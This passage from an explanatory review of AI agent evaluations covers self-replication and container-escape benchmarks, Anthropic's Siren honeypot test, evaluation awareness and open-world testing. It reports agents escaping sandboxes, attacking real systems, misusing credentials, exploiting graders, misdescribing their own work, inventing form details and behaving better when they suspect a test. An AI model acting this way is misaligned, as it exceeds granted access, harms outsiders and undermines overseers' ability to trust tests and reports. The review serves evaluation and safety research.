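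This rule is hard to apply to ExploitGym, whose makers can't prove that a bug is unexploitable. Removing every unsolved task would also remove the hardest solvable ones. Designers who keep unsolved tasks can report them separately and give the agent an approved way to stop. Having that option was enough to make Anthropic's research model give up in reruns of its incident.

If designers deliberately make a task impossible, a pass reveals a shortcut or a faulty grader, because no agent can pass it honestly. The transcript can also show what the agent tried when it got stuck. Including these tasks in the average would lower the score of an agent that correctly gave up, so they belong outside it.

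## How can a test measure whether an agent is able to widen its access?

Some evaluators run capability evaluations in which gaining access is the task, whereas in a sealed benchmark any gain in access is a fault. They tell the agent to get out of its environment, or to acquire something, and see how far it gets. The agent passes if it ends the run with something it could not reach at the start, so the score measures how well the agent can change its own permissions.

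### Replication as the first target

This approach predates the incidents of 2026. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023), published by ARC Evals, now called METR, studied what it named autonomous replication and adaptation. It defines this as an agent's ability to make money, buy computing power with it, install itself on new machines, and change strategy when one fails.

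Kinniment and colleagues chose this target because it is very hard to set limits on what a system with that ability could do. It could run thousands of copies of itself for years, and the copies could pay for more computing power, build themselves better tools or commit fraud on a large scale. A test of one copy with a fixed budget would reveal little about these possibilities. The definition does not require a model to steal its own weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because Kinniment and colleagues wanted a threshold that would still be useful if a person had already leaked the weights.

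The team built four agents, three on GPT-4 and one on Anthropic's Claude 1.3, and gave each the same 12 tasks. One of the easiest was to find a password in a set of files. Harder tasks included installing a language model on a rented server and obtaining a real student's university login by phishing, with the student's consent. Human overseers watched the runs and simulated the results of dangerous actions. In the phishing task, they intercepted the emails and played the student. When an agent refused a task by writing that it could not complete it, the overseer replaced that sentence with one announcing a plan, because the aim was to test ability, not willingness.

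The agents completed only the easiest tasks. They often made plausible plans and carried out many of the steps, but got stuck when something went wrong. In the phishing task, one agent researched a different person with the same name as its target, a mix-up much like the one that led Claude Opus 4.7 to attack a real company.

Kinniment and colleagues chose tasks that they considered easier than replicating in the real world. An agent that fails these tasks is therefore very unlikely to be able to replicate, but an agent that passes them may still be unable to. The failures were good evidence that the agents tested were far from replicating but, as the researchers warned in their report, not that the next generation of models would be.

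### From separate stages to a complete chain

The UK AI Security Institute's RepliBench (2025) has 20 tasks that cover the stages of replication: obtaining money, computing power and model weights, installing a copy on a new machine, and keeping it running. The tasks are simplified versions of steps such as passing a financial service's identity checks or buying computing power from a cloud provider. According to the institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of these tasks, and by summer 2025 two models succeeded more than 60% of the time. The leading models did best at obtaining money and computing power, and struggled to copy themselves onto new machines and stay there.

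An agent's average score on separate tasks is a poor guide to whether it could do them all in sequence. If an agent completed each of four stages 60% of the time, independently of the others, it would complete the whole chain about 13% of the time (0.6⁴). The true figure could be higher, since an agent doing the whole job can retry or pick an easier route, or lower, since an early mistake can spoil a later stage.

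*Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) tested the stages as one continuous task. Agents had to break into a server with a deliberate flaw, copy a model and its software onto it, and start the copy. A run succeeded if the copy answered requests. Claude Opus 4, from May 2025, took full control of the server in all 36 of its runs but produced a working copy in only two (6%). Opus 4.6, released nine months later, took control in 35 of 36 runs and produced a working copy in 29 (81%). The success rate for OpenAI's models rose from 0% with GPT-5 to 33% with GPT-5.4. The Claude models' improvement came entirely after the break-in, in the late stages where the models tested on RepliBench had been weak.

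Claude and GPT models have no access to their own weights, so they copied those of an openly available model, Qwen. Some Qwen models copied themselves, and the best, Qwen3.6-27B, succeeded in 33% of runs. In one demonstration, it spread from its first machine to three more, on three continents, in 2 hours and 41 minutes without human help.

The test was easy because each server had one simple flaw and no defences, and the agents knew its address. Air and colleagues think the main obstacle outside the laboratory would be finding vulnerable machines with graphics processors large enough to run the model.

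*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) rated the evidence for autonomous replication as "speculative" because the two studies it assessed conflicted. One gave models direct access to the target machine and reported that they could replicate. In the other, the original RepliBench study, models fell short on some of the steps replication requires. The rating is fair for the models it covers, which date from mid-2025 or earlier. Later models have completed all the steps on undefended targets, but it is still unclear how they would do against defended ones. It may stay unclear because, as Uuk and colleagues point out, no responsible researcher could test the most dangerous abilities under fully realistic conditions.

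Developers now give this ability less weight in their decisions. Air and colleagues report that Anthropic has dropped it from the thresholds for its stricter ASL-3 safeguards, and that OpenAI has moved it to a research category, so it no longer holds up a release.

### Escaping a sandbox inside another sandbox

SandboxEscapeBench, released in March 2026, tests a single step in more detail by measuring whether an agent can break out of a container (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026, *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape*). Many developers run their agents in containers, which separate a program from the rest of a computer but share the computer's operating system kernel. This makes a container lighter than a virtual machine and usually easier to escape.

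To test escape safely, the researchers put the container inside a virtual machine and the flag in the virtual machine's files. An agent that gets out of the container can read the flag, but the virtual machine, which has no known flaws, still separates it from the evaluators' own computer.

This protects the evaluators better than it protects anyone else, because the agent can reach the external internet and its instructions permit anything necessary to complete the challenge. Later in 2026, agents in similar conditions attacked strangers' systems. The outer wall also needs regular checking, because OpenAI's strongest models have since escaped from a hardened virtual machine. An evaluator who runs this benchmark today should cut the internet connection first.

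The 18 tasks cover faulty settings, flaws in the software that runs containers, and kernel flaws. A security expert rated the difficulty of each task from 1 to 5. Level 1 tasks are obvious configuration mistakes that a professional could exploit in under ten minutes, and level 5 tasks would take one to two hours. The researchers wrote a reference solution for every task to prove it was solvable. The agent passes a task if it submits the exact text of the flag.

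Each model made five attempts at each task. The table gives the percentage of attempts that succeeded.

| Model | Token limit per attempt | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2.5 million | 67 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.5 million | 87 | 73 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27 |
| GPT-5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 0 | 49 |
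| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2.5 million | 100 | 100 | 41 | 0 | 14 | 52 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 million | 100 | 87 | 66 | 0 | 47 | 64 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 69 | 0 | 33 | 66 |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 71 | 0 | 47 | 68 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 100 million | 100 | 100 | 86 | 30 | 87 | 84 |

The first two columns of results show that, by late 2025, the strongest models escaped every time from containers with the kinds of mistakes that busy developers make. Marchand and colleagues advise developers not to rely on an ordinary container alone.

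The levels are less reliable at the top. Mythos Preview did much better at level 5 than at level 4, so the tasks that take a person longest are evidently not always the hardest for a model. Level 4 has only two tasks, and therefore ten attempts per model, and one of the two other experts who checked the ratings had put both tasks at level 3.

Marchand and colleagues say that Mythos Preview saturates the benchmark, meaning that it solved every task at least once in five attempts. They compare this 100% with a 56% success rate for Opus 4.5, released less than five months earlier. This exaggerates the progress, because it compares a share of tasks with a share of attempts. On the same measure, the rise is from 52% to 84%, and Mythos Preview also had 40 times the token limit. Even so, the public tasks now barely distinguish between the strongest models. The researchers have kept a private set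 in reserve.

### Compute, retries and crashes

For the original models, each tenfold increase in the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. This held for the average over many tasks, but a single task might go from impossible to solvable at some threshold. A model's failure at one budget is therefore weak evidence that it would fail at a larger one.

A test should also account for retries, because a sandbox fails if the agent escapes even once. Many attempts in the original experiment cost about a dollar. If an agent escapes with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one escape in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 0.2, Mythos Preview's rate on the hardest task, ten attempts would give an 89% chance. An evaluator who wants to know whether a sandbox will contain an agent should report this figure for a realistic number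 of attempts.

In all 14 of Mythos Preview's failed attempts in the longer runs, the agent crashed its own sandbox while trying to exploit it. Marchand and colleagues count a crash as a failure because it would attract attention and leave the agent unable to act. That is sensible for predicting successful attacks, but it means the score partly measures how careful the agent was and may understate what a more cautious agent with the same knowledge could do.

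During development, models also found four unintended ways to reach the flag. Two used default login details for the virtual machine instead of exploiting the flaw planted in the container. The researchers closed these routes and read transcripts of successful escapes to look for more. A test of escape therefore needs the same audits as any other benchmark.

### A scale for growth

These tests all record whether an agent reached a particular goal. Chojecki (2025), in *An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI*, proposes to measure how fast an agent improves itself. The Autonomous AI Scale runs from fixed scripts (AAI-0) to full artificial general intelligence (AAI-4), with a further level for superintelligence. It combines up to ten scores, for abilities such as planning, memory and tool use, into an index C between 0 and 1. The self-improvement coefficient is the rate at which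 C rises with resources:

κ = dC/dR, or over a period, κ = (C₂ − C₁) / (R₂ − R₁)

R is the total cost of the resources the agent has used, including computing time, fees for outside services and human operators' time. To reach AAI-2, an agent must, among other conditions, keep κ above zero in at least one domain for seven days in a row.

Suppose an agent starts with an index of 0.40. It spends $10,000 on revising its own tools and reaches 0.44, then spends another $10,000 and reaches 0.47. With R in thousands of dollars, κ is 0.04/10 = 0.004 in the first period and 0.03/10 = 0.003 in the second, so the returns are falling. Over both periods together, κ is 0.07/20 = 0.0035.

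R counts all the resources the agent spends, wherever they came from, so κ is not the capability gained per unit of resources that the agent obtained for itself. Suppose the same agent now breaks into a computing cluster, uses $20,000 worth of processing there, and reaches 0.51. Over the whole history, κ rises to 0.11/20 = 0.0055 if nobody logs the stolen processing, and falls to 0.11/40 = 0.00275 if somebody does. You can't tell from either value that the agent gained access to anything. A measure of widening access would have to count the cluster as a result, for instance as the value of computing power gained per dollar spent, where a ratio above 1 would mean that the agent could pay for its own growth.

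The proposal's "expansion closure" test comes closer to measuring this. An agent passes if it finds and installs a new kind of tool, does better on tasks that need the tool, and loses the gain when evaluators take the tool away. Removing the new access to see what it contributed is a good idea that other designers could borrow, whatever they think of the proposal's scale.

Chojecki did not measure κ for any real agent. The paper's values of 0.007 and 0.012 are for imaginary systems, and it only outlines the benchmark needed to measure real ones. The invented numbers are also inconsistent with the paper's index, which is a geometric mean and should therefore be zero if any component is zero. Two systems with a zero for self-revision have indices of 0.13 and 0.40. The paper also proves that an AAI-3 agent will become superintelligent in finite time, but the proof assumes that every ability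 still below its threshold keeps rising by at least a fixed amount per unit of resources, which is most of what a sceptic would dispute.

### Unknown flaws, teams and unwilling agents

Every task in SandboxEscapeBench uses a type of weakness that security researchers have already documented. Marchand and colleagues chose these because a fixed set of known flaws provides a stable measure. But OpenAI's agents first reached the internet in 2026 through previously unknown flaws, and finding such a flaw is a different skill from exploiting a familiar one. When Marchand and colleagues told Opus 4.5 which weakness to look for, its success on hard tasks roughly doubled, so finding the weakness was a large part of the difficulty. Models may also remember published attacks from their training data, a problem that ExploitGym partly avoids.

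A high score on known flaws is good evidence that an agent could escape a neglected sandbox, but a low score is only weak evidence that a well-maintained sandbox would hold. Designers could learn more about well-maintained sandboxes by adding containers with no planted flaw, where any escape would reveal a weakness they had missed. Because escaping these containers might be impossible, the test would be safe only without any outside connection.

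These tests also examine one agent's run at a time, whereas the break-in at Hugging Face combined the discoveries of several agents. If one agent can only find a password and another can only use it, each fails when tested alone, but together they get in. To test for this, evaluators would need to give a group of agents a shared place to leave notes and record what the group can reach by the end.

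Finally, the agents were instructed to escape or replicate, so passing isn't evidence that they would try either unprompted. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute reported no evidence that models had attempted to replicate spontaneously, even as their scores on RepliBench rose.

Inclination can still affect a capability score, because some models refuse the task. Kinniment and colleagues overrode refusals, Air and colleagues excluded them, and Marchand and colleagues counted them as failures. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of its 82 replication runs, and counting those as failures would lower its success rate from 33% to 15%. On SandboxEscapeBench, GPT-5.2 scored well below the older GPT-5. Marchand and colleagues suggest that new training may have weakened its skills as an agent, but its low score may reflect reluctance as much as lack of skill. GPT-5.2 stopped working before its budget ran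 out in 92% of failed attempts, and in nearly half of all attempts it wrote something resembling a refusal, often asking for proof of authorisation. A user who removed this reluctance could find the model more capable than its score suggests.

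## How can a test measure whether an agent will widen its access?

Evaluators measure an agent's inclination to widen its access, not just its skill at doing so, by giving it an ordinary job, leaving a way out of its environment, putting something useful outside, and recording what it does. On November 24, 2026, Anthropic published a test of this kind called Siren, which it now runs on new Claude models before release.

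### How Siren works

In *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*, O’Rahilly and Kaviani (2026) built 26 sandboxes with deliberate weaknesses to study what models do when they escape, and why. Some are containers, others are virtual machines, and others use namespaces, a Linux feature that limits which parts of a computer are visible to a program.

The agent gets a routine software development or operations task. The test places a honeypot just outside the sandbox: a file, a credential or an imitation internet service that would make the task easier. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that the scenarios also contain "tempters", such as a deadline or a warning about the consequences of failure. The prompt never gives the agent permission to leave the sandbox.

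Suppose an agent has to repair a failing backup but lacks the password for the storage server. A faulty setting lets it see the host computer's files, one of which contains an administrator's password. The agent can report that it lacks a password, look through the host's files, or log in as the administrator.

The combinations produce more than 1,700 fixed scenarios, so every model takes the same test. The tests run inside a second sandbox with no connection to the outside world, according to a WIRED report quoted in Slashdot's *Anthropic Created a Honeypot To Lure AI Agents Into Misbehaving* (2026). This is safer than SandboxEscapeBench, which also nests one sandbox in another but leaves the internet connection open. Anthropic tested six models without its products' usual safeguards: Claude Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2, and the 5.5 versions of Opus, Sonnet and Haiku.

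Unlike an ordinary benchmark, Siren contains openings that its designers planted, so they know where to look for an agent's first step beyond the access it was given.

### Looking, using and misusing

Siren has three measures, which 杨 (2026), in *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*, a Chinese news report, carefully distinguishes:

- Reaching outside: the agent accesses something beyond the boundary, or tries to.
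- Use: the agent uses what it found there.
- Misaligned use: the agent uses it in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allows.

In the invented example, opening the host's files counts as reaching outside, and logging in as the administrator is probably misaligned use. An agent that sees the password, does not use it and tells the user about the faulty setting has reached outside but has not misused anything.

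The four newest models (Mythos 5.2 and the three 5.5 models) reached outside in 21% to 32% of scenarios. Their rate of misaligned use was 0.6% to 1.6%, compared with 12.7% for Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Mythos 5. Misaligned use can only happen after a model reaches outside, so when the newest models reached outside, misaligned use followed somewhere between about 2% (0.6/32) and 8% (1.6/21) of the time.

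These measures are easy to confuse. According to the WIRED report, the newest models "fell for the honeypot" 0.6% to 1.6% of the time. Someone who took that as the rate at which the models left the sandbox would underestimate that rate by a factor of at least 13.

Which measure matters more depends on who is asking. A security team may treat any attempt to cross a boundary as a breach, since the agent may see private data even if it never uses the data. Misaligned use is a better guide to the agent's conduct, but graders must judge what counts as a reasonable reading of the task, and they can get that wrong.

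The large gap between old and new models is unlikely to be chance. Each sandbox appears in about 65 of the 1,700 scenarios, so the scenarios are not independent. If results from the same sandbox had a correlation of 0.1, the scenarios would contain about as much information as 230 independent ones (1,700 / (1 + 64 × 0.1)). The standard error for Mythos 5 would then rise from 1.1 points to about 2.9, which is still small next to a gap of 24 points. But differences among the newest models mean little, because a single sandbox could account for a rate of 0.6% (about ten scenarios) or 1.6% (about 27).

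A separate escape evaluation with more than 1,800 scenarios supports the same conclusion. Faisal reports that Mythos 5 used outside material in 39% of them, compared with 5.1% for Sonnet 5.5, 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 3.1% for Mythos 5.2.

### What made agents reach outside

Siren's designers also changed the prompts and tools to see what affected the rate of reaching outside. The table gives the results Faisal reports, with the first three rows in percentage points and the fourth as a relative reduction.

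| Change | Effect on reaching outside |
|---|---|
| Remove deadlines and warnings about cost | Changed by at most 6 points |
| Remove text that gives the agent broad authority over its machine, or tells it to search thoroughly and report what it checked | Fell by 23 to 26 points in five of the six models |
| Give the agent a tool for reporting weaknesses | Fell by 7 to 33 points |
| Name the type of sandbox and state six rules about its boundary | Fell by 68% to 96% |
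| Combine the rules, the reporting tool and auto mode | Fell to between 0% and 3.7% of scenarios |

The agents responded much more to instructions they could take as permission than to pressure, which made little difference. Opus 4.7 made a similar mistake in Anthropic's incidents, when it assumed a real company was part of its exercise. People often tell an agent that it has full control of a machine, or to look everywhere for the cause of a fault, so the finding about instructions probably applies beyond the test.

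One of the six rules told the agent to "stop and say so when the task needs something you were not given". 杨 reports that with the rules in place, the newest models reached outside in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, down from at least 21%. That is a reduction of roughly 90% or more, so the smallest reduction in the table, 68%, must belong to Mythos 5 or Mythos 5.1, the two models that misused outside material most.

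The reporting tool gives an agent an alternative to exploiting a weakness or abandoning the task. Auto mode, a feature of several Anthropic products, checks an agent's actions before they run. With all three measures in place, misaligned use fell to zero in five models and to 0.1%, or about two scenarios, in Mythos 5.

Every barrier in Siren is deliberately weak, so its results can't support Faisal's conclusion that clear rules "do more than any wall". A properly configured sandbox would have stopped the agent whatever the prompt said. 杨 reports Anthropic's more cautious view that these measures are no substitute for configuring and patching the sandbox. Auto mode also may not work as well elsewhere. When Anthropic tested its auto-mode classifiers on its three main incidents, they would have blocked only two.

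### Tasks with no permitted solution

In Siren, leaving the sandbox makes a task easier. Anthropic has also built tests in which an agent must break a rule to succeed, as part of recreating its own incidents and those of other companies. One is a misconfigured capture-the-flag exercise whose only solution lies outside the stated scope. Others require the agent to probe or break its sandbox, and another uses parts of the attack on Hugging Face.

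Mythos 5 was again the most likely to act against outsiders or leave its sandbox. In the capture-the-flag exercise, it took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Such an action crosses a stated limit in this exercise, whereas the prompts in the original incidents did not say which systems were in scope.

These rates are hard to interpret because Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 took harmful actions only after writing, correctly, that their environment was simulated. On a real system they might have stopped, or they might have called that simulated too, as Mythos 5 did while it was on the real internet. A simulated test can't show which they would have done, because the claim is always true there. Anthropic is therefore cautious about generalising from these results. Its reruns of the real transcripts are better evidence on this point,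 because the model's claim was false there and researchers could see whether correcting it changed the model's behaviour.

Anthropic acknowledges that its pre-release checks had not led it to expect misalignment this severe. It had never tested a security exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its scope, though its testing now includes one. The omission is understandable, but it shows how much a propensity test depends on what its designers think to include, since a low rate applies only to the kinds of opening they thought to test.

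### What happens when a model suspects a test?

Even if Siren's results are accurate, the newest models may not have improved and may only be better at recognising when they are being tested. Some of the evidence fits this explanation. Mythos 5.2 has one of the lowest rates of misaligned use, and it is also the model most affected by evaluation awareness in Anthropic's automated audits.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, describes how Anthropic measures this. An investigator uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to review each audit transcript. A judge then scores evaluation awareness from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more means that the awareness affected a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. cheema objects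 that Anthropic says almost nothing about the size or direction of the effect. That is a serious omission, because 43% could mean that the model behaved better, worse or just differently.

Some experiments suggest that models behave better when they suspect they are being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, by Hobbhahn (2025) of the safety research group Apollo Research, describes one such experiment on an older model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned being tested less often and misbehaved more.

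A small experiment on a newer model found a larger effect. In the LessWrong post *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Claude Fable 5.2 a honeypot task and measured how often it took a forbidden shortcut. Adding one line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour cut the rate from 34% to 7%. The same line made hardly any difference for the earlier Fable 5.1 (57% and 53%). The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

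Other evidence suggests that agents can behave worse when they suspect a scenario isn't real. Oscar O'Rahilly, one of Siren's developers, told WIRED that other experiments suggest Claude acts more responsibly when it thinks a scenario is real. In Anthropic's recreated incidents, the newer models likewise did harm only after calling the environment simulated.

In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, OpenAI researchers Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in safety evaluations and in comparable real use. They studied long tasks in which an agent meets a warning, a restriction or an obstacle and has to decide how to respond. All six models did worse in the evaluations. The gaps were largest for the models that most often stated a wrong idea of what the evaluation was testing.

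Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Telling the models they were being evaluated had no significant effect. Naming the correct objective shifted success rates substantially in one direction, and naming an incorrect one shifted them substantially in the other.

This may explain why the other results conflict. A model that thinks it is in a hacking exercise may treat an opening in its sandbox as part of the puzzle and go through it. If it thinks the test is about respecting limits, it has a reason to stay inside. The line that changed Fable 5.2's behaviour both announced a test and said that the test measured behaviour. This explanation is plausible but untested across developers, and it does not account for Fable 5.1, which saw the same line and carried on.

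For a test like Siren, suspicion could therefore raise or lower the measured rate, and counting how often a model mentions a test doesn't show which. A designer could learn more by running the same scenarios with different stated objectives, one about respecting boundaries and another about technical skill. If the rate of misaligned use barely changed, the objection would be much weaker. If the rate was 1% with one objective and 20% with the other, reporting only the 1% would be misleading.

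Even this would not be conclusive, because a sentence in a prompt may not change what a model infers from everything else it sees. Models' answers about their own conduct also depend on who might see them. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 was more likely to admit possible harm when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

### Making a test look like real use

Another approach is to remove signs that a scenario is a test. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes how the UK AI Security Institute tried this for scenarios in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company and has opportunities to sabotage safety research.

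The researchers started with Petri, an open-source tool from Anthropic. In Petri, one language model runs the test by playing the user and inventing the output of the tested model's tools. Without enough guidance, the model running the test may create suspiciously convenient tools or obviously fake output. The researchers therefore studied the requests that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding product, sends to its model, and built a scaffold with the same tools, pattern of requests and handling of long conversations.

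To check whether this worked, they collected records of their colleagues' work with Claude Code and wrote a summary of each task. They ran those tasks through the new scaffold and asked models to tell the real records from the simulated ones. Because the tasks were the same, a model could tell them apart only by differences in the environment.

The models did little better than guessing. When they saw one record of each kind, most were right less than half the time, and the best, a preliminary version of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. In another comparison on the sabotage scenarios, Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged the new scaffold's records less like a test than those from standard Petri in 74% of cases.

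When asked, models could still reliably tell the sabotage scenarios apart from ordinary coding work. UK AISI's *Investigating models for misalignment* therefore distinguishes between awareness caused by the environment, which the scaffold mostly removed, and awareness caused by the task, which remained. The second kind may be unavoidable for high-stakes work that models seldom do in real life.

The models also still remarked, unprompted, that they might be in a test. The preliminary Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases without written reasoning and 17.1% with it, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5% and 36.3%. Petri complicates such counts because the model running the test can go back and try another approach if the tested model shows signs of suspecting a test. Counting only the final attempt will give a lower rate than counting every attempt, so Souly and colleagues calculate both.

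Souly and colleagues found no sabotage by any of the four models they tested, which included GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. The two newest Claude models in the test often refused tasks openly, for instance when the research would reduce models' autonomy. This is encouraging, but they point out that a model might sabotage research only when it was confident it wouldn't be caught. The tested models also date from 2025, and newer Claude models show more evaluation awareness in Anthropic's audits.

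The same check would suit a honeypot test. Siren's tasks are routine, so they are less likely than the sabotage scenarios to reveal that they are tests. The honeypot itself is harder to disguise, because an unlocked file that holds exactly the missing password may look as convenient to a model as Petri's invented tools did. Designers could take records of real work, add a honeypot to half of them, and see whether models identify those records as tests.

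### From a rate under temptation to a rate in use

Even a perfectly disguised honeypot test would not measure how often agents misuse access in ordinary work, because its designers put an opening in every scenario. In symbols,

P(misuse) = P(opening) × P(misuse | opening)

The left side is the chance of misuse in a typical task. P(opening) is the chance that the agent comes across a way out that leads to something useful, and P(misuse | opening) is the chance that it misuses what it finds. Siren estimates only P(misuse | opening), for its own mix of sandboxes and prompts.

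If one real task in 1,000 contained an opening like those in Siren, an agent with a misuse rate of 1.6% would misuse outside access in about 1.6 of every 100,000 tasks, and one with Mythos 5's rate of 25.8% in about 26. The true frequency of openings is unknown, and both results change in proportion to it.

This calculation also shows why evaluators build temptation into their tests. At 1.6 cases per 100,000 ordinary tasks, they would have to examine about 187,000 tasks for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case. If every task gave the agent an opening to widen its access, fewer than 200 would be enough, provided the scenarios were independent.

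Evaluators can instead replay real work. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment*, by OpenAI researchers (2026), takes real conversations with identifying details removed and has the new model continue them. Because the situations come from actual use, the model has fewer signs that it is being tested. But replay is an inefficient way to find rare behaviour, for the reason just given. The two methods complement each other, since replay can help estimate how often agents get a chance to widen their access, and honeypots can show what they do with it.

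A drop in Siren's rate doesn't guarantee an equal drop in misuse, because more capable agents find more openings. Going from 25.8% to 1.6% makes misuse about 16 times less likely at each opening, but a model that found 16 times as many openings would misuse about as many as before. O'Rahilly and Kaviani add that more capable models can also do more serious things once they are outside, which a count of incidents does not reflect.

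The available results for Mythos 5 vary widely with the set-up. It misused outside material in 25.8% of Siren's scenarios and took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts at the exercise with no permitted solution. In the UK AI Security Institute's exercise on the live internet, it overstepped in nine of 43 runs (21%). These figures count different things, and none measures the model's general tendency to break rules. Mythos 5 did worse than Mythos 5.1 in both Siren and the recreated exercise, so such tests seem better at ranking closely related models than at predicting how often a behaviour will occur.

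### Training against the test

O'Rahilly told WIRED that Anthropic had added training on respecting boundaries to newer models, using examples to imitate and a few reinforcement learning environments. O'Rahilly thinks this could be a major reason for the improvement, and adds that models reason about whether to give in to temptation, so smarter ones may do better. According to 杨, Anthropic has not fully established the cause.

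If training caused the improvement, that is good for customers, because safety training is meant to change behaviour. But it also makes the test harder to interpret. A model that has practised on similar scenarios may have learned to respect boundaries in general or to recognise a honeypot.

Training can reduce misuse much more on a test than in real use. Suppose a model misuses 25% of openings to widen its access, whether or not they look like honeypots, and training eliminates misuse only at those that do. If 90% of the test's openings look like honeypots but only 10% of those in real use do, the misuse rate falls to 2.5% on the test and 22.5% in real use.

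peralice's experiments are a warning that something like this can happen. Fable 5.2 took shortcuts in about 10% of runs on a honeypot benchmark still in development, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. But on a task with an accidental flaw, taken from the benchmark Terminal-Bench, it exploited the flaw. In some of the honeypot runs, it also misdescribed its own solution, which the author at first mistook for errors by the grader. The post tentatively concludes that Fable 5.2 exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does, and that the big improvement is limited to particular, recognisable openings.

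Some evidence also supports the more hopeful explanation. Anthropic found that adding alignment training environments reduced biased reasoning on an evaluation kept out of training. This is a better test of general improvement than retesting on familiar scenarios, but it measures how a model reasons about evidence, not whether it leaves a sandbox.

Keeping Siren's scenarios out of the training data would not solve the problem by itself. Anthropic uses Siren to decide what to address in new models. If developers change a model until its Siren score improves, they are selecting for that score even if the model never trains on the scenarios. A fairer check would use sandboxes that the training team has never seen and that play no part in decisions about what to fix. It would also include accidental flaws from ordinary benchmarks, because nobody designed those flaws to look tempting.

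## Can agents be evaluated on real tasks in the open world?

Siren shows what agents do with openings that its designers planted. Evaluators can also give an agent a real job and examine closely how it handles obstacles and openings that nobody planted. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues call this an open-world evaluation in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (2026). They proposed it in May, two months before the break-in at Hugging Face, and their main worry was that benchmark scores had become a poor guide to what agents can do in practice.

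### Why a score can be too high or too low

Kapoor and colleagues argue that a benchmark score reflects accidents of the test environment as well as the ability being tested. The score can be too high because a task precise enough to grade automatically is also precise enough for developers to train on. A capable agent can also score too low if it runs into a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep out automated visitors), a request limit or a button it cannot click.

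Clearing such obstacles by hand or spending thousands of dollars on each attempt is impractical in a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, so benchmarks tend to measure average performance on a small budget. Kapoor and colleagues instead want to know the most an agent can do under good conditions, because abilities that are rare and expensive today may soon be common.

A typical open-world evaluation takes place among real users and services and consists of one or a few tasks that would each take a person days or weeks. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, and evaluators produce a detailed reading of the transcript instead of an average score. No single feature determines whether an evaluation counts as open-world. Kapoor and colleagues include a project in which Claude plays a Pokémon game, even though it runs in a sandbox, because it is one very long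 task that people assess by watching what happens.

Letting people help may also remove one reason agents widen their access. Many of the agents in the 2026 incidents were stuck and had nobody to ask. In Siren, a tool for reporting weaknesses made agents less likely to reach outside.

### Publishing an app

For their first experiment, Kapoor and colleagues told an agent to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. They kept the programming easy because they were more interested in the bureaucracy around it, including security certificates, a public privacy policy, compliance forms and Apple's review. The agent, Claude Opus 4.6 in a scaffold called OpenClaw, had administrator rights on a virtual Mac, and accounts with GitHub, Gmail and Apple's developer programme. The run would count as a success if Apple published the app, and the team also recorded how often a person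 had to step in.

The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, completed the forms and submitted everything in about 45 minutes. Apple approved it ten days later. The run cost about $1,000. Building and submitting the app cost $25, and almost all the rest went on checking whether Apple had reached a decision. During the wait, the agent began delegating these checks to subagents and keeping shorter memory files, although nobody had asked it to save money. Its running cost fell from $35 an hour to $3. At the original rate, ten days of checking would have cost about $8,400.

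People intervened five times. Four interventions were unrelated to the agent's ability, because Apple's rules required a person for some steps and the scaffold crashed once. The fifth came when the agent lost track of login details it had received earlier. A team member suggested reusing them and dealing with the two-factor prompt. The agent instead found and used a stored key for the Apple account, so it never had to complete the login.

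Kapoor and colleagues treat this as recovery from a memory lapse, which is reasonable because the team had given the agent the account. But agents in several of the 2026 incidents also got past an obstacle by finding and using a credential. An evaluator can tell these cases apart only by knowing whose credential it was and what the agent was authorised to do with it.

The transcript also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form instead of asking for one, which the successful outcome had hidden. The team had told the agent that it was being evaluated and that avoidable requests for help would count against it, which may have discouraged it from asking. Kapoor and colleagues defend telling the agent about the evaluation on the grounds that a success demonstrates the ability either way. That holds for publishing an app, but the invented number is evidence about propensity,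 and the instructions may have helped to produce it.

Apple's approval was also a rough measure of quality. The published app has a sound switch that does nothing, and its store screenshot has formatting errors.

### What one run can support

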